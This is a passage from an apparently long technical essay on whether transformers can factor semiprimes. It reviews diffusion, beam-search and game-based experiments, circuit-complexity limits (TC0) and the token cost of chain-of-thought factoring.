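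Failed runs usually ended with two numbers whose product was nearly right. For 3,776,028,761 (59,393 × 63,577), the method ended with 59,229 × 63,789. Both factors are wrong, but their product is too large by less than 0.1% and differs from the correct one in only four bits.

The often-quoted limit of 56 bits is roughly the longest length at which the success rate was above zero. Random guessing would also succeed sometimes at that length, since trying 16,384 random primes below 2^28 would factor about one 56-bit number in 450.

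### One guess after thousands of passes

O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since tried diffusion with much larger networks in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026). They trained transformers that read N and all the bits of both factors at once. In training, a program hid a block of bits in each factor and the network had to fill them in. To factor a number, the network starts with all the factor bits hidden and guesses them. The program then repeatedly hides new blocks in random places, and the network guesses again, using its previous probabilities as a hint. The blocks get shorter over time.

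This method multiplies the factors only at the end, so each run produces a single guess. After 16,384 passes, a network with 325 million parameters was right for 87.6% of numbers of up to 30 bits. A second network of the same size, trained for longer, was right for 8.3% of numbers of up to 40 bits. Freivalds and colleagues reached 31% with a far smaller network, but they could check 16,384 guesses for each number. A random prime below 2^20 has only about a 1 in 41,000 chance of being a factor of a given 40-bit number, so the larger network supplies much more of the answer itself.

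However, the training data left out only the test products, not their prime factors. Only 3,512 primes lie below 2^15, and the 30-bit network saw each of them nearly a million times on average. It also saw each product outside the test set about 266 times. For 40-bit numbers, training used about 5.7 billion examples, although only about 3.4 billion different products exist. The networks had learned to fill gaps in a multiplication table they had mostly seen, which is an easier test than the one with unfamiliar primes.

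### Every extra bit doubles the training

O'Donoghue and colleagues also measured scaling laws, which describe how results improve with more training, larger models or more passes. The length of the number mattered most. For factors of 15 to 18 bits, each additional bit roughly doubled the training needed to reach the same loss. Trial division also takes twice as much work for each additional bit in the factor, and the researchers describe their method as a kind of learned brute-force search. The factors in a 2,048-bit RSA key have 1,024 bits each. If the trend held that far, learning to find them would take about 10^302 times as much training as learning to find 20-bit factors.

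In the earlier paper, Freivalds and colleagues found that a linear increase in training time reduced the number of passes exponentially. They suggested that one huge training run might make long numbers quick to factor afterwards. If training has to double with every added bit of the factors, such a run soon becomes impossible.

The success rate rose slowly with more passes. Going from 1,024 to 16,384 passes raised it from 64.6% to 87.6% for 30-bit numbers and from 1.9% to 8.3% for 40-bit numbers. Increasing the model's size helped less consistently. A network with two billion parameters always had the lowest loss or tied for it, but one with a billion was sometimes worse than one with 325 million.

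The loss can be misleading, because a network can predict most of the bits without factoring. In a typical training example, parts of both factors are visible. If the first ten bits of one factor are visible and only the first five of the other, dividing N by the longer piece gives most of the missing five. The last bits can be recovered in a similar way. According to the paper's calculation, a predictor that copies the visible bits and does this arithmetic gets about 73% of all bits right. Networks trained on factors of 24 bits or more, with a limited training budget, levelled off at about this accuracy. With plain sampling, no network factored any number until its loss fell below this predictor's.

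### Adding a search

A beam search gives the network more help. It fixes the bits of the two factors one at a time, starting with the highest, and keeps only the most probable partial answers, up to 1,024. It also discards any partial answer that can no longer lead to N. For example, if N is 143 and each factor has four bits, the search discards any partial answer in which one factor starts with 0. That factor would be at most 7 and the other at most 15, so their product would be at most 105.

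O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the search on numbers of 32 to 56 bits, using a lightly trained network with two billion parameters. The search factored about 15.5% of the 32-bit numbers and none of the 56-bit ones. The network's ranking helps explain the success at 32 bits, because the arithmetic check leaves many candidates. Even when only the last bit of each factor is undecided, typically thousands of partial answers still pass the check. By a rough count, a search that ranked them at random would keep the right one only a few percent of the time. However, the search runs the network well over 100,000 times for each number.

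### The 68-bit number

The paper's abstract reports "successfully factoring 68-bit integers" as an advance over the earlier 56 bits. This result did not use beam search. A network with 12 billion parameters made one guess for each of 15,523 numbers of 68 bits, using 500 passes per guess, and no guess was exactly right.

The researchers then applied a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. It uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to find the rest of a prime factor when somebody already knows about the first half of its bits. For these 34-bit factors, the first 18 bits were enough. One of the guesses matched the first 19 bits of a factor, and the lattice method recovered the remaining ones:

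182,990,651,592,147,505,079 = 15,850,613,929 × 11,544,704,351

To test whether this was luck, the paper compares the network with a guesser that has learned nothing. The guesser picks a random number between √N and 2^34 as the larger factor and divides N by it to get the smaller. Over the same 15,523 numbers, it would match at least 18 bits 0.62 times on average, which gives it about a 46% chance of at least one success. The network did slightly better on shorter matches, getting the first ten bits of a factor right for 189 numbers, against about 152 for the guesser. It had therefore learned a little about the likely sizes of the factors. But O'Donoghue and colleagues don't regard its one success as reliable factoring, and one success in 15,523 attempts is no reason to think that the network can factor 68-bit numbers.

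### Factoring as a board game

*Searching for Primes* (Crasmaru, 2026) turns factoring into a one-player game. The board is a square with as many rows and columns as each factor has bits. Each token is worth a power of two that depends on its diagonal. The player can slide a token along its diagonal or replace it with two tokens on the next diagonal, each worth half as much, so the total value remains N, the number being factored. The player wins when every occupied column has tokens in the same rows. The occupied rows then give one factor in binary, and the occupied columns give the other. For 143, two replacements and three slides on a four-by-four board give the factors 11 and 13.

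A network with at most 1.2 million parameters learned to imitate the replacement moves from games in which a program already knew the factors. As a hint, the network received the number of 1s in the binary form of each factor. Crasmaru writes that the imitating network never finds a full solution, but the paper's results show that it sometimes does when the numbers are small. It solved 70% of 16-bit numbers, up to 8% of 24-bit numbers and about 5% of 32-bit numbers.

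The 16-bit result is weak evidence that the network learned to factor, because it had almost certainly trained on every possible product. There are only 23 eight-bit primes, and so at most 276 products, and each round of training used 256 random ones.

The network solved no 128-bit numbers, although it predicted 93% of the individual moves correctly. Most moves are routine, but one mistake ruins the game. A 32-bit game takes about 60 moves, so a network with 95% accuracy per move has a 0.95^60, or about 5%, chance of making no mistakes. In a test on 24-bit numbers, a network solved every game when it was also shown how many tokens each diagonal should hold at the end. Those counts depend on the factors, so the game is easy to play once the factors are known.

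Crasmaru then combined the network with a tree search like that of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The search simulates up to 20,000 continuations before each move, and an exact test checks whether a finished game gives the right factors. The combined system factored four out of five 23-bit numbers and two out of five numbers of 31 or 32 bits. Over 60 moves, the search can run up to about 1.2 million simulations, but there are only 3,030 sixteen-bit primes to try as factors.

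### Networks that learn about factors without finding them

Blake's classifier of prime ratios didn't factor anything, and its 72% accuracy probably came from biased training data. Blake proposed using a series of such networks to narrow down the ratio until Lawrence's method works. For a 260-digit number, this would take about 431 correct answers in a row. Blake calculates that even 97.5% accuracy would give only about a 1.8 × 10^−5 chance of success. At 72% accuracy, the chance would be about 3 × 10^−62.

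Another network handled numbers up to 10^15, or about 50 bits, but on a different task. Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, replaced every whole number with a tree that shows the pattern of its prime factorisation but not the primes themselves. For example, 6, 10, 14 and 15 all have the same tree, because each is the product of two different primes. A small GPT-2-style transformer was trained on the trees of the first 100 billion numbers and then predicted missing or upcoming trees from their neighbours. It was right about 40% of the time. Simple regularities, such as every fourth number being divisible by 4, could account for part of this accuracy. Even a correct tree doesn't reveal any of the number's factors.

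Resonator networks are closer to real factoring. *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2022) encodes numbers as long vectors and uses a resonator network to search for two vectors that combine to give the vector for N. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, the network repeatedly compares its current estimates with a stored list of possible factors, which rules the method out for 300-digit primes.

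Tests of language models without written reasoning tend to use broader questions than factoring. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, for example, uses easy maths problems, so it doesn't show how large a number these models can factor in a single pass.

### Ordinary programs at the same sizes

Pollard's rho method takes roughly √p steps, so it is a fairer baseline than trial division at these lengths. The table compares it with the main experiments.

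| Length of N | Experiment | Work per number | Factored | Steps of the rho method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 bits | O'Donoghue and colleagues | 16,384 passes | 87.6% | about 180 |
| 32 bits | Freivalds and colleagues | up to 8,192 passes | 98% | about 260 |
| 31–32 bits | Crasmaru | about 1.2 million simulations | 2 of 5 | about 260 |
| 40 bits | Freivalds and colleagues | up to 16,384 passes | 31% | about 1,000 |
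| 68 bits | O'Donoghue and colleagues | 500 passes and the lattice method | 1 of 15,523 | about 130,000 |

Each pass also takes a lot of computation. A pass of the 325-million-parameter network over the 60 tokens of a 30-bit problem takes about 39 billion operations, counted as for Gemma 3 in the previous section. By comparison, msieve took about five billion clock cycles to factor a 59-digit number, which has almost 200 bits.

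Freivalds and colleagues also say that standard methods factor numbers of the lengths they studied in a fraction of a second, while their network can take several minutes. The rho method needs about eight times as many steps at 68 bits as at 56 bits, so its time should grow from 0.03 seconds to roughly a quarter of a second. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* is a challenge to write faster factoring programs for ordinary computers. By default it uses primes of at least 111 bits, whose products have more than 220 bits.

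## Which parts of the task fit into a fixed number of layers?

The networks in the previous section learned little about factoring, but other weights might do better with the same number of layers. To find out what the best possible weights could do, theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Multiplication and division of long numbers are in this class, but nobody knows whether primality testing or factoring is.

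### From layers to gates

A gate takes some bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it with the same number of layers for every input length, while the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Without threshold gates, the class is called AC0.

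Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and low-precision numbers can solve only problems in TC0. Low precision here means that the bits per value grow only as the logarithm of the text's length, which is about enough to number the positions (20 bits for a million tokens). Each transformer layer multiplies activations by weights, adds values across positions and turns attention scores into proportions. A few layers of threshold gates can do each of these operations for all positions at once. If one transformer layer takes c layers of gates, L transformer layers take c × L, however long the text is.

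*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proved that transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits per value grows as any fixed power of the text's length.

However, an ordinary transformer may not be able to solve everything in TC0. Attention compares pairs of positions, so its work grows as the square of the text's length, while a TC0 circuit's size can grow as the cube or any other fixed power. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, gave the network more positions to compute in by appending filler tokens to the input. With enough filler tokens and logarithmic precision, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, and making them wider doesn't let them solve any more. If the precision stays constant as the text grows, they can solve only the problems in AC0.

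### Multiplication and division

A circuit can avoid most of the sequential steps in long multiplication, even though carries move from right to left. To multiply 617 by 853, it first multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds the products that belong in the same column. These column sums don't depend on one another. From right to left, they are 21, 38, 79, 38 and 48.

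The last digits of these sums form the number 88,981. Their tens digits, shifted one place to the left, form 437,320. Adding these two numbers gives 526,301.

A circuit doesn't have to compute the carries in this addition one after another either. A position receives a carry if the digits at some position to its right add up to at least 10 and the digits at each position in between add up to at least 9. The circuit can check this for all pairs of positions at the same time.

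For two 300-digit numbers, the circuit has 300 rows to add instead of three. It can use columns three digits wide. The sum of 300 three-digit numbers is less than a million, so each column's sum fills at most two columns, and again only two numbers remain. Longer numbers need wider columns but no additional rounds.

TC0 also includes multiplying many long numbers together and dividing one long number by another, which Chiang credits to a 2002 proof by Hesse and colleagues. The main idea is to turn multiplication into addition by working with remainders modulo small primes. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2, 6 and 5, we add their exponents, 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 3⁴, which is 4, and so does the product, 60. A circuit does this for many small primes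 at once and then reconstructs the product from the remainders, which is the harder part of the proof.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply the primes, divide the product by one prime to get the other, and check a proposed pair of factors.

### Finding a prime

The model also has to find primes, and this step isn't known to fit into a fixed number of layers. Practical primality tests for long numbers rely on modular exponentiation, or raising a number to a large power and taking the remainder after division. The simplest test, described earlier, checks whether 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N.

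The result about multiplying many numbers doesn't help here, because 2^(N−1) is a product of N − 1 twos, which is far too many factors for any circuit if N has 300 digits. Repeated squaring needs only about 1,000 squarings, but they have to run one after another, as in a time-lock puzzle. If the circuit didn't take remainders along the way, the numbers would soon be too long to store. No one has found a way to compute such powers in a fixed number of layers or proved that it's impossible.

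The size of the exponent affects whether a power can be computed in a fixed number of layers. In the earlier RSA example, a circuit can encrypt a message by multiplying five copies of it and dividing once. But in real RSA, the private exponent is usually about as long as N, so decryption has the same problem as the primality test.

A model could avoid testing by storing a list of primes in its weights, as described earlier. A million 300-digit primes take up about 125 megabytes, and multiplying them in pairs gives about 500 billion different products. The model could factor any of these products in a fixed number of layers by dividing it by each of the million primes in parallel.

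### What mathematicians have proved about primality

*A Lower Bound for Primality* (Allender, Saks and Shparlinski, 1999) proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that for a weaker kind of circuit, the number of gates needed to test whether an n-bit number is prime grows exponentially in some power of n. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that check whether the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of a fixed prime, such as 3.

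The idea is to show that anyone with a fast primality test could use it to count the ones in a string of bits:

1. To count the ones, it is enough to know the remainders that their number leaves modulo several small primes.
2. To get the remainder modulo 7, we put two zeros between neighbouring bits and read the result as a binary number. Since 2³ = 8 leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 7, every 1 in the string adds 1 to the remainder. The string 1011 becomes 512 + 8 + 1 = 521, which leaves a remainder of 3, because the string has three ones.
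3. To confirm the 3, we subtract it and check whether 518 is a multiple of 7. We can do this with primality tests alone, by adding many different multiples of 7 to 518 and testing each result. None is prime, because all of them are multiples of 7. If we had started from 520, which isn't a multiple of 7, we would soon have found a prime, such as 520 + 21 = 541.

The third step uses randomly chosen multiples, but for every length there is a fixed selection that works for all numbers of that length. A circuit can include this selection and run all the tests in parallel. So if primality tests took only a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, counting would too. Razborov and Smolensky showed in the 1980s that the weaker circuits can't count within those limits, so they can't test for primality either.

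The proof shows that testing for primality is at least as hard as counting. TC0 circuits can already count using threshold gates, so the proof doesn't settle whether primality is in TC0.

It does limit transformers with constant precision. Svete and colleagues place these in AC0, a class of still weaker circuits, even when they use filler tokens. Primality testing is beyond AC0, so these transformers can't test arbitrarily long numbers for primality. They can't multiply such numbers either, since Allender and colleagues note that multiplication is also beyond AC0. Nor can they write the smallest prime factor of any such number, as the two-block network in an earlier section did for numbers below 100,000. A prime's smallest prime factor is the prime itself, so the answer would show whether the input is prime. This argument doesn't cover a network that only has to factor semiprimes.

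### Why nobody can rule out factoring

Proving that factoring is outside TC0 seems far beyond current methods. The proof for the weaker circuits already fails if their counting gates check for multiples of 6 instead of multiples of a prime. According to undated lecture notes from the University of Washington, nobody can rule out the "absurd possibility" that circuits with these multiples-of-6 gates can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

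If small, fixed-depth circuits with gates that test for multiples of 6 could solve every problem in NP, factoring would be in TC0. Each binary digit of a number's smallest prime factor is the answer to a yes-or-no question in NP, so these circuits could compute all the digits in parallel, and TC0 contains everything they can compute.

Theorists can exclude some other problems from TC0 by making an assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal list satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is one of the hardest problems in NP, so it is outside TC0 unless all of NP is in TC0. Nobody has shown that factoring is one of the hardest problems in NP or in any similar class, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Computing the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries, is the only problem on their list known to be outside TC0 without any assumption,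 and it seems much harder than factoring. Even this result applies only to circuits that a simple program can construct for every input length.

### What a few more layers can do

The results so far apply to transformers whose number of layers stays the same however long the input gets. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) let the number of layers grow as the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds only a few layers. They proved that such transformers can recognise every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each string once.

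For example, suppose five cups stand in a row and each symbol in a text stands for one way of rearranging them. We can find their final order by applying the rearrangements one by one. We can also combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in the earlier addition example, so that 1,024 of them take only ten rounds. Under a widely believed conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the final order for texts of every length.

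According to the theorem, for any regular language, a suitable transformer with d layers can handle strings of up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 symbols. That is 54 symbols for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80 layers. (The paper's introduction gives limits about twice as high, which don't follow from this formula.) These lengths are based on a known construction, and a better one might need fewer layers.

Widening the network helps much less. A transformer with a fixed number of layers remains in TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input's length. It also remains in TC0 if it can write only logarithmically many intermediate steps.

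The researchers also trained transformers on the cup task, using only rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. They measured how far into a text each network still got at least 95% of the answers right, and kept the best result for each size. With 6 to 24 layers, every 4.8 additional layers roughly doubled this length, while the theoretical construction needs four layers per doubling. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven symbols to the length.

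The fitted formulas give about 310 symbols for 24 layers at a width of 512. A six-layer network would need a width of nearly 2^49 to reach the same number. That width is a huge extrapolation, since the experiment tested only four widths, up to 1,024.

It is less clear how much additional layers would help with the primes. Svete and colleagues show that transformers can match circuits of logarithmic depth, or depth that grows as a fixed power of the logarithm, by repeating a block of layers a number of times that grows at the same rate. But nobody knows how to do modular exponentiation with so little depth and only polynomially many gates. Repeated squaring takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of bits, so a 300-digit number needs far more rounds than a few dozen layers can do.

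### One model and one length

TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can conclude little from it about a particular model at a particular input length. For short numbers, a few layers are enough for trial division or a table of all the answers, as described earlier. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits don't rule out solving hard problems when the input is short.

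Even if a problem is in TC0, an existing model may not be able to solve it. The fixed number of layers could be 10 or 10,000, and the number of gates could grow as the square of the input length or as its twentieth power. Division is in TC0, for example, but we can't infer from this alone whether a 60-layer model can divide a 600-digit number by a 300-digit one.

We have to count a model's operations and sequential steps, as we did in an earlier section, to find out whether it can factor numbers of a given length in one pass.

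### Why networks don't learn multiplication

Even if the right weights exist, training may not find them. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. The training set had 80,800 examples, about 0.1% of all possible pairs. After ordinary training, the networks got about 1% of the products and about 81% of the individual digits right. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

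These networks wrote the last digit of the product first, which makes the task easier because carries move from the last digit toward the first. They learned the digits at both ends but never the middle ones, which depend on the most digit pairs. In the prime-product task, the transformer writes the first digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from every other column.

The researchers then gave the two-layer network an additional training target, the running sum in each column before it is split into a digit and a carry. In 617 × 853, the last column adds up to 21, so we write 1 and carry 2. The next column adds up to 38, and the carry makes it 40, so we write 0 and carry 4. The remaining running sums are 83, 46 and 52. A simple readout attached to attention heads in the second layer was trained to predict these sums. The network wasn't given any written steps, yet it got 99% of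 the products right.

Another method, called implicit chain of thought, reached 100%. It starts training with the full written calculation and removes eight more tokens from it after each pass through the data, until only the question and the answer are left. Bai and colleagues found that the resulting network's first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at different positions, where the second layer looks them up.

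Two layers are therefore enough for this task, and the ordinary network failed because training didn't find the right weights. Other models may not fail, though, since the paper mentions another group's two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

### A list of divisors instead of Euclid's algorithm

Networks can also learn a method we might not expect. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor of pairs of numbers up to one million. Euclid's algorithm does this with a chain of divisions, each using the remainder from the one before. The networks instead learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest number on the list that divides both inputs.

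At first, the network recognised only divisors that are easy to identify from a number's last digits. In ordinary decimal notation, these are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each multiplied by 1, 5 or 25. When the correct answer was 15, the network output 5, and when it was 7, the network output 1. It still got 84.7% of random pairs right, because most pairs have a small greatest common divisor, and about 61% have none larger than 1. In a test that covered the divisors from 1 to 100 equally, it recognised only 13.

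The number base mattered much more than the size of the network. The network recognised 38 of the 100 divisors in base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but only two in base 11. In base 30, a one-layer network with fewer than 300,000 parameters was right on 93.3% of random pairs, while a 24-layer network with 714 million parameters was right on 93.4%.

The list grew when Charton trained the networks on more small numbers and more pairs with large common divisors. The best networks then recognised 91 of the 100 divisors, including every prime up to 53. They still used a list, and training added small primes to it roughly in order. Recurrent networks gave similar results, so learning a list isn't specific to transformers.

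Such a list doesn't help with larger primes. The numbers 526,301 and 528,007 share a factor, found in an earlier section with Euclid's algorithm, but a network whose list stops at 100 would answer 1.

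## Which limits do written reasoning steps remove, and which remain?

Written reasoning steps remove two limits: the lack of private memory and the small number of serial steps. They don't reduce the computation needed for factoring. A model that can write before it answers can do the product-first task with little more than multiplication, but in the given-number task it still has to do as much computation as the best known factoring algorithm.

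### Picking the primes on a scratchpad

Suppose that a model has a scratchpad, a stretch of text that it can read back but the user doesn't see. It can then write a product-first line as follows:

1. In the scratchpad, it draws 6, 1 and 7, then 8, 5 and 3. These are its only random choices, and each of them is now a token in the text.
2. It starts the visible answer. Both primes are in the text, so it multiplies them and writes the first digit of the product, 5. The next pass multiplies them again and writes 2, and so on until 526,301 is complete.
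3. It copies 617 and 853 from the scratchpad.

The user sees the product first, but the model draws the primes before multiplying them. If it draws the primes uniformly, the visible lines have exactly the target distribution.

The pasting trick no longer works, as with a random seed in the prompt, because the model copies 617 and 853 from the scratchpad whatever product a tester pastes in. The tester could get another number's factors this way only by writing them in the scratchpad first, which requires already knowing them.

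The scratchpad must still be available to the model when it has to give the factors. A user might ask for a semiprime in one message and for its factors in the next. If the chat interface discards the scratchpad after each turn, as in the Hangman games, the model has to factor its own number.

### How much a longer chain adds

Each written token starts a new pass through the layers, so a chain of thought also adds serial depth. How much it adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input's length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, distinguish these cases:

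| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need very little memory (proportional to log n) |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, such as the cup task, but no problem that needs more memory than a fixed multiple of n |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

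A logarithmic number of steps adds almost no computational power. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which each token follows from those before it. For an input of a million tokens, 20 steps (about log₂ n) with two possible tokens each allow only about a million chains. The circuit therefore grows by a polynomial factor and stays in TC0.

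A transformer that writes a polynomial number of reasoning steps can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a tape. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. The transformer finds the symbol at the machine's current position by attending to the latest token that records a write there. The text serves as the machine's memory, although the model never erases anything.

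The construction requires a slightly unusual transformer, with an extra kind of normalisation and attention restricted to earlier positions. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

The result means that a chain of polynomial length is enough to test long numbers for primality, because primality testing is in P. The previous section left open whether a single pass can do this, since nobody knows how to do it in a fixed number of layers. For a 300-digit candidate, the simple test needs about 1,000 squarings. The model can write down the 300-digit remainder after each squaring and start the next one from there, so a test takes about 300,000 tokens.

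Only about one number in 690 of this size is prime. If the model first discards every candidate with a prime factor below a million, it has to test about 28 numbers for each prime it finds, which takes about eight million tokens. A laptop finds such a prime in a fraction of a second. Still, the model can now do every part of the product-first task by a known method.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues prove a more detailed version of the same idea. If a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates solves a problem with T gates, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing about T tokens. The transformer's numbers can have constant precision, and the number of entries in each of its vectors only has to grow as the logarithm of the input's length.

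Their example is a circuit with two inputs and two gates. The first gate reverses the first input, and the second gate takes the AND of the result and the second input. For the inputs 0 and 1, the transformer does the following:

1. It reads the two inputs as tokens 1 and 2. Like most transformers, it adds a fixed vector to each token to mark its position. Here that vector also holds an instruction, which gives the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs.
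2. At position 2, the instruction is "NOT, 1". Attention fetches the 0 from position 1, the small network turns it into a 1, and the model writes this as token 3.
3. At position 3, the instruction is "AND, 2, 3". Attention fetches the 1 from position 2 and the 1 from position 3, and the model writes 1 as token 4, which is the answer.

The model writes one token per gate, and each gate's inputs are already in the text when the model reaches that gate, so the length of the chain depends on the number of gates, not on the circuit's depth. Multiplying two ten-bit numbers such as 617 and 853 by the school method takes fewer than a thousand gates, and so fewer than a thousand one-bit tokens.

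A wider transformer can compute more per token. If its width can grow polynomially with the input's length and its precision logarithmically, it can simulate a TC0 circuit while computing one token.

The instructions are part of the weights and differ for each input length, so the weights can contain useful facts about numbers of a particular length, as in the stronger hardness assumption from the second section. With such weights, chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. A transformer could therefore factor with such a chain if and only if factoring has circuits of polynomial size, and cryptographers assume that no such circuits exist.

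### Can training produce the steps?

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks: evaluating expressions such as (2 + 3) × 4 and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime. They assume, as the limit on the cup task does, that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows as the logarithm of the input's length. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can answer either task directly at every length.

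When a transformer writes out its steps, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, however long they are. For example, to evaluate (2 + 3) × 4 modulo 7, the model writes the expression, then 5 × 4, then 6. Feng and colleagues trained networks on these two tasks and two others. Networks that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while networks trained on written solutions learned to produce such solutions.

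Modulo 2, the equations are the kind a sieve has to solve at the end of a factorisation, so a chain can handle that stage too. But the written method copies the whole system each time it eliminates a variable. For the 656 million equations in Eric Lu's factorisation, the chain would have to write almost 3 × 10^26 coefficients.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks that seem to need many sequential steps: the cup task, repeated squaring modulo a prime below 1,000, and finding the output of a random circuit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from networks that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning steps.

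| Task | Input length | 1 layer | 3 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 3 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Cups | 6 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Repeated squaring | 6 | 19 | 40 | 52 |
| Repeated squaring | 30 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Repeated squaring | 126 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Circuits | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Circuits | 63 | 62 | 73 | 66 |

Guessing gives 20% accuracy for the cups and 50% for the circuits, so more layers helped only with short inputs. Networks that wrote the intermediate results did much better on all three tasks. For repeated squaring, even a one-layer network is enough in principle if it writes each result. Starting from 2 with the modulus 997, it writes 4, 16, 256, 731 and so on. Each of these numbers is a single token, but a 300-digit remainder would take hundreds.

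Written steps also let a network learn from correct intermediate results as well as final answers. To separate this advantage from the added depth, the researchers trained a third group of networks to predict the intermediate results at the input positions, without writing them. These networks did better than those trained only on final answers, but worse than those that wrote the steps.

The squaring task is weaker evidence about depth than it seems. Because the modulus p is prime, anyone can use the time-lock shortcut from an earlier section to replace the huge exponent with its remainder modulo p − 1. Even the longest inputs then need fewer than 20 squarings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the conditions under which cryptographers expect repeated squaring to be serial.

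### What happens when the chain is removed?

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner test, using the cup task with the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Small networks that wrote the order of the cups after each rearrangement were right every time, for up to 128 rearrangements. The researchers then replaced the finished written steps with text that contained none of their results before the networks answered. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

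They also trained networks without a chain, but with the correct order as a target at every position. These networks could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. That is far more than one rearrangement per layer, which is what one would expect if the networks combine neighbouring rearrangements in parallel.

In another experiment, networks that wrote only every second order, every fourth, and so on stayed at chance. Only networks that wrote every order succeeded. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input. But their four-layer networks could follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so they should have had more than enough depth to combine two per written step. The networks with shorter chains probably failed because of training.

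The results for larger models are also hard to attribute to depth. The researchers gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters the same task in words. When it could reason in writing, the largest model got 62% right with four rearrangements and 29% with eight. Without written reasoning, no model got more than 3% right for any number of rearrangements. But the models did equally badly without it on two related tasks that a fixed number of layers can solve, so something other than serial depth must have contributed.

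Once a chain of reasoning is written, answering from it takes little further computation. On competition mathematics problems, shuffling the sentences of a model's reasoning before it answered changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, while shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as deleting the chain. The order of the steps matters while the model is working them out, but afterwards it only has to find the sentence that contains the answer. Similarly, if a chain contains the line "526,301 divided by 617 leaves 0", one more division gives the other factor.

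### How many tokens does factoring take?

In the given-number task, the model can't write the primes first because it doesn't know them. It can use its chain to search for them, though. For 526,301, it could write each prime followed by the remainder of the division. The last few lines would be:

- 607: 32
- 613: 347
- 617: 0

617 is the 113th prime, so the search takes 113 lines. With one token per digit and two separators per line, that makes about 800 tokens. If the model also writes out each long division, it might need 40 tokens per line, or about 4,500 in total. Either length fits in an ordinary answer.

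For a twenty-digit semiprime, the model may have to try all 455 million primes below ten billion. At about 22 tokens per line, that is ten billion tokens, which would take more than three years to write at 100 tokens a second.

Pollard's rho method does much better. A single pass is too shallow for its roughly 100,000 steps, but in a written chain of reasoning the model can do them one after another. Earlier results stay in the text, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The calculation takes fewer than ten million tokens, or about a day of writing. The added depth saves work here because it makes a better algorithm usable.

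For much longer numbers, the model would use the number field sieve. The largest Gemma 3 does about 54 billion operations per token. Even if it used every operation as efficiently as a sieve program does, it would need about 3 × 10^20 tokens of written reasoning to factor a 600-digit semiprime.

| Number | Method | Tokens | Time at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 526,301 | Trial division | about 800 | 8 seconds |
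| 20 digits | Trial division | up to 10^10 | 3 years |
| 20 digits | Pollard's rho | under 10^7 | about a day |
| 250 digits | Number field sieve | 3 × 10^9 | 1 year |
| 600 digits | Number field sieve | 3 × 10^20 | 100 billion years |

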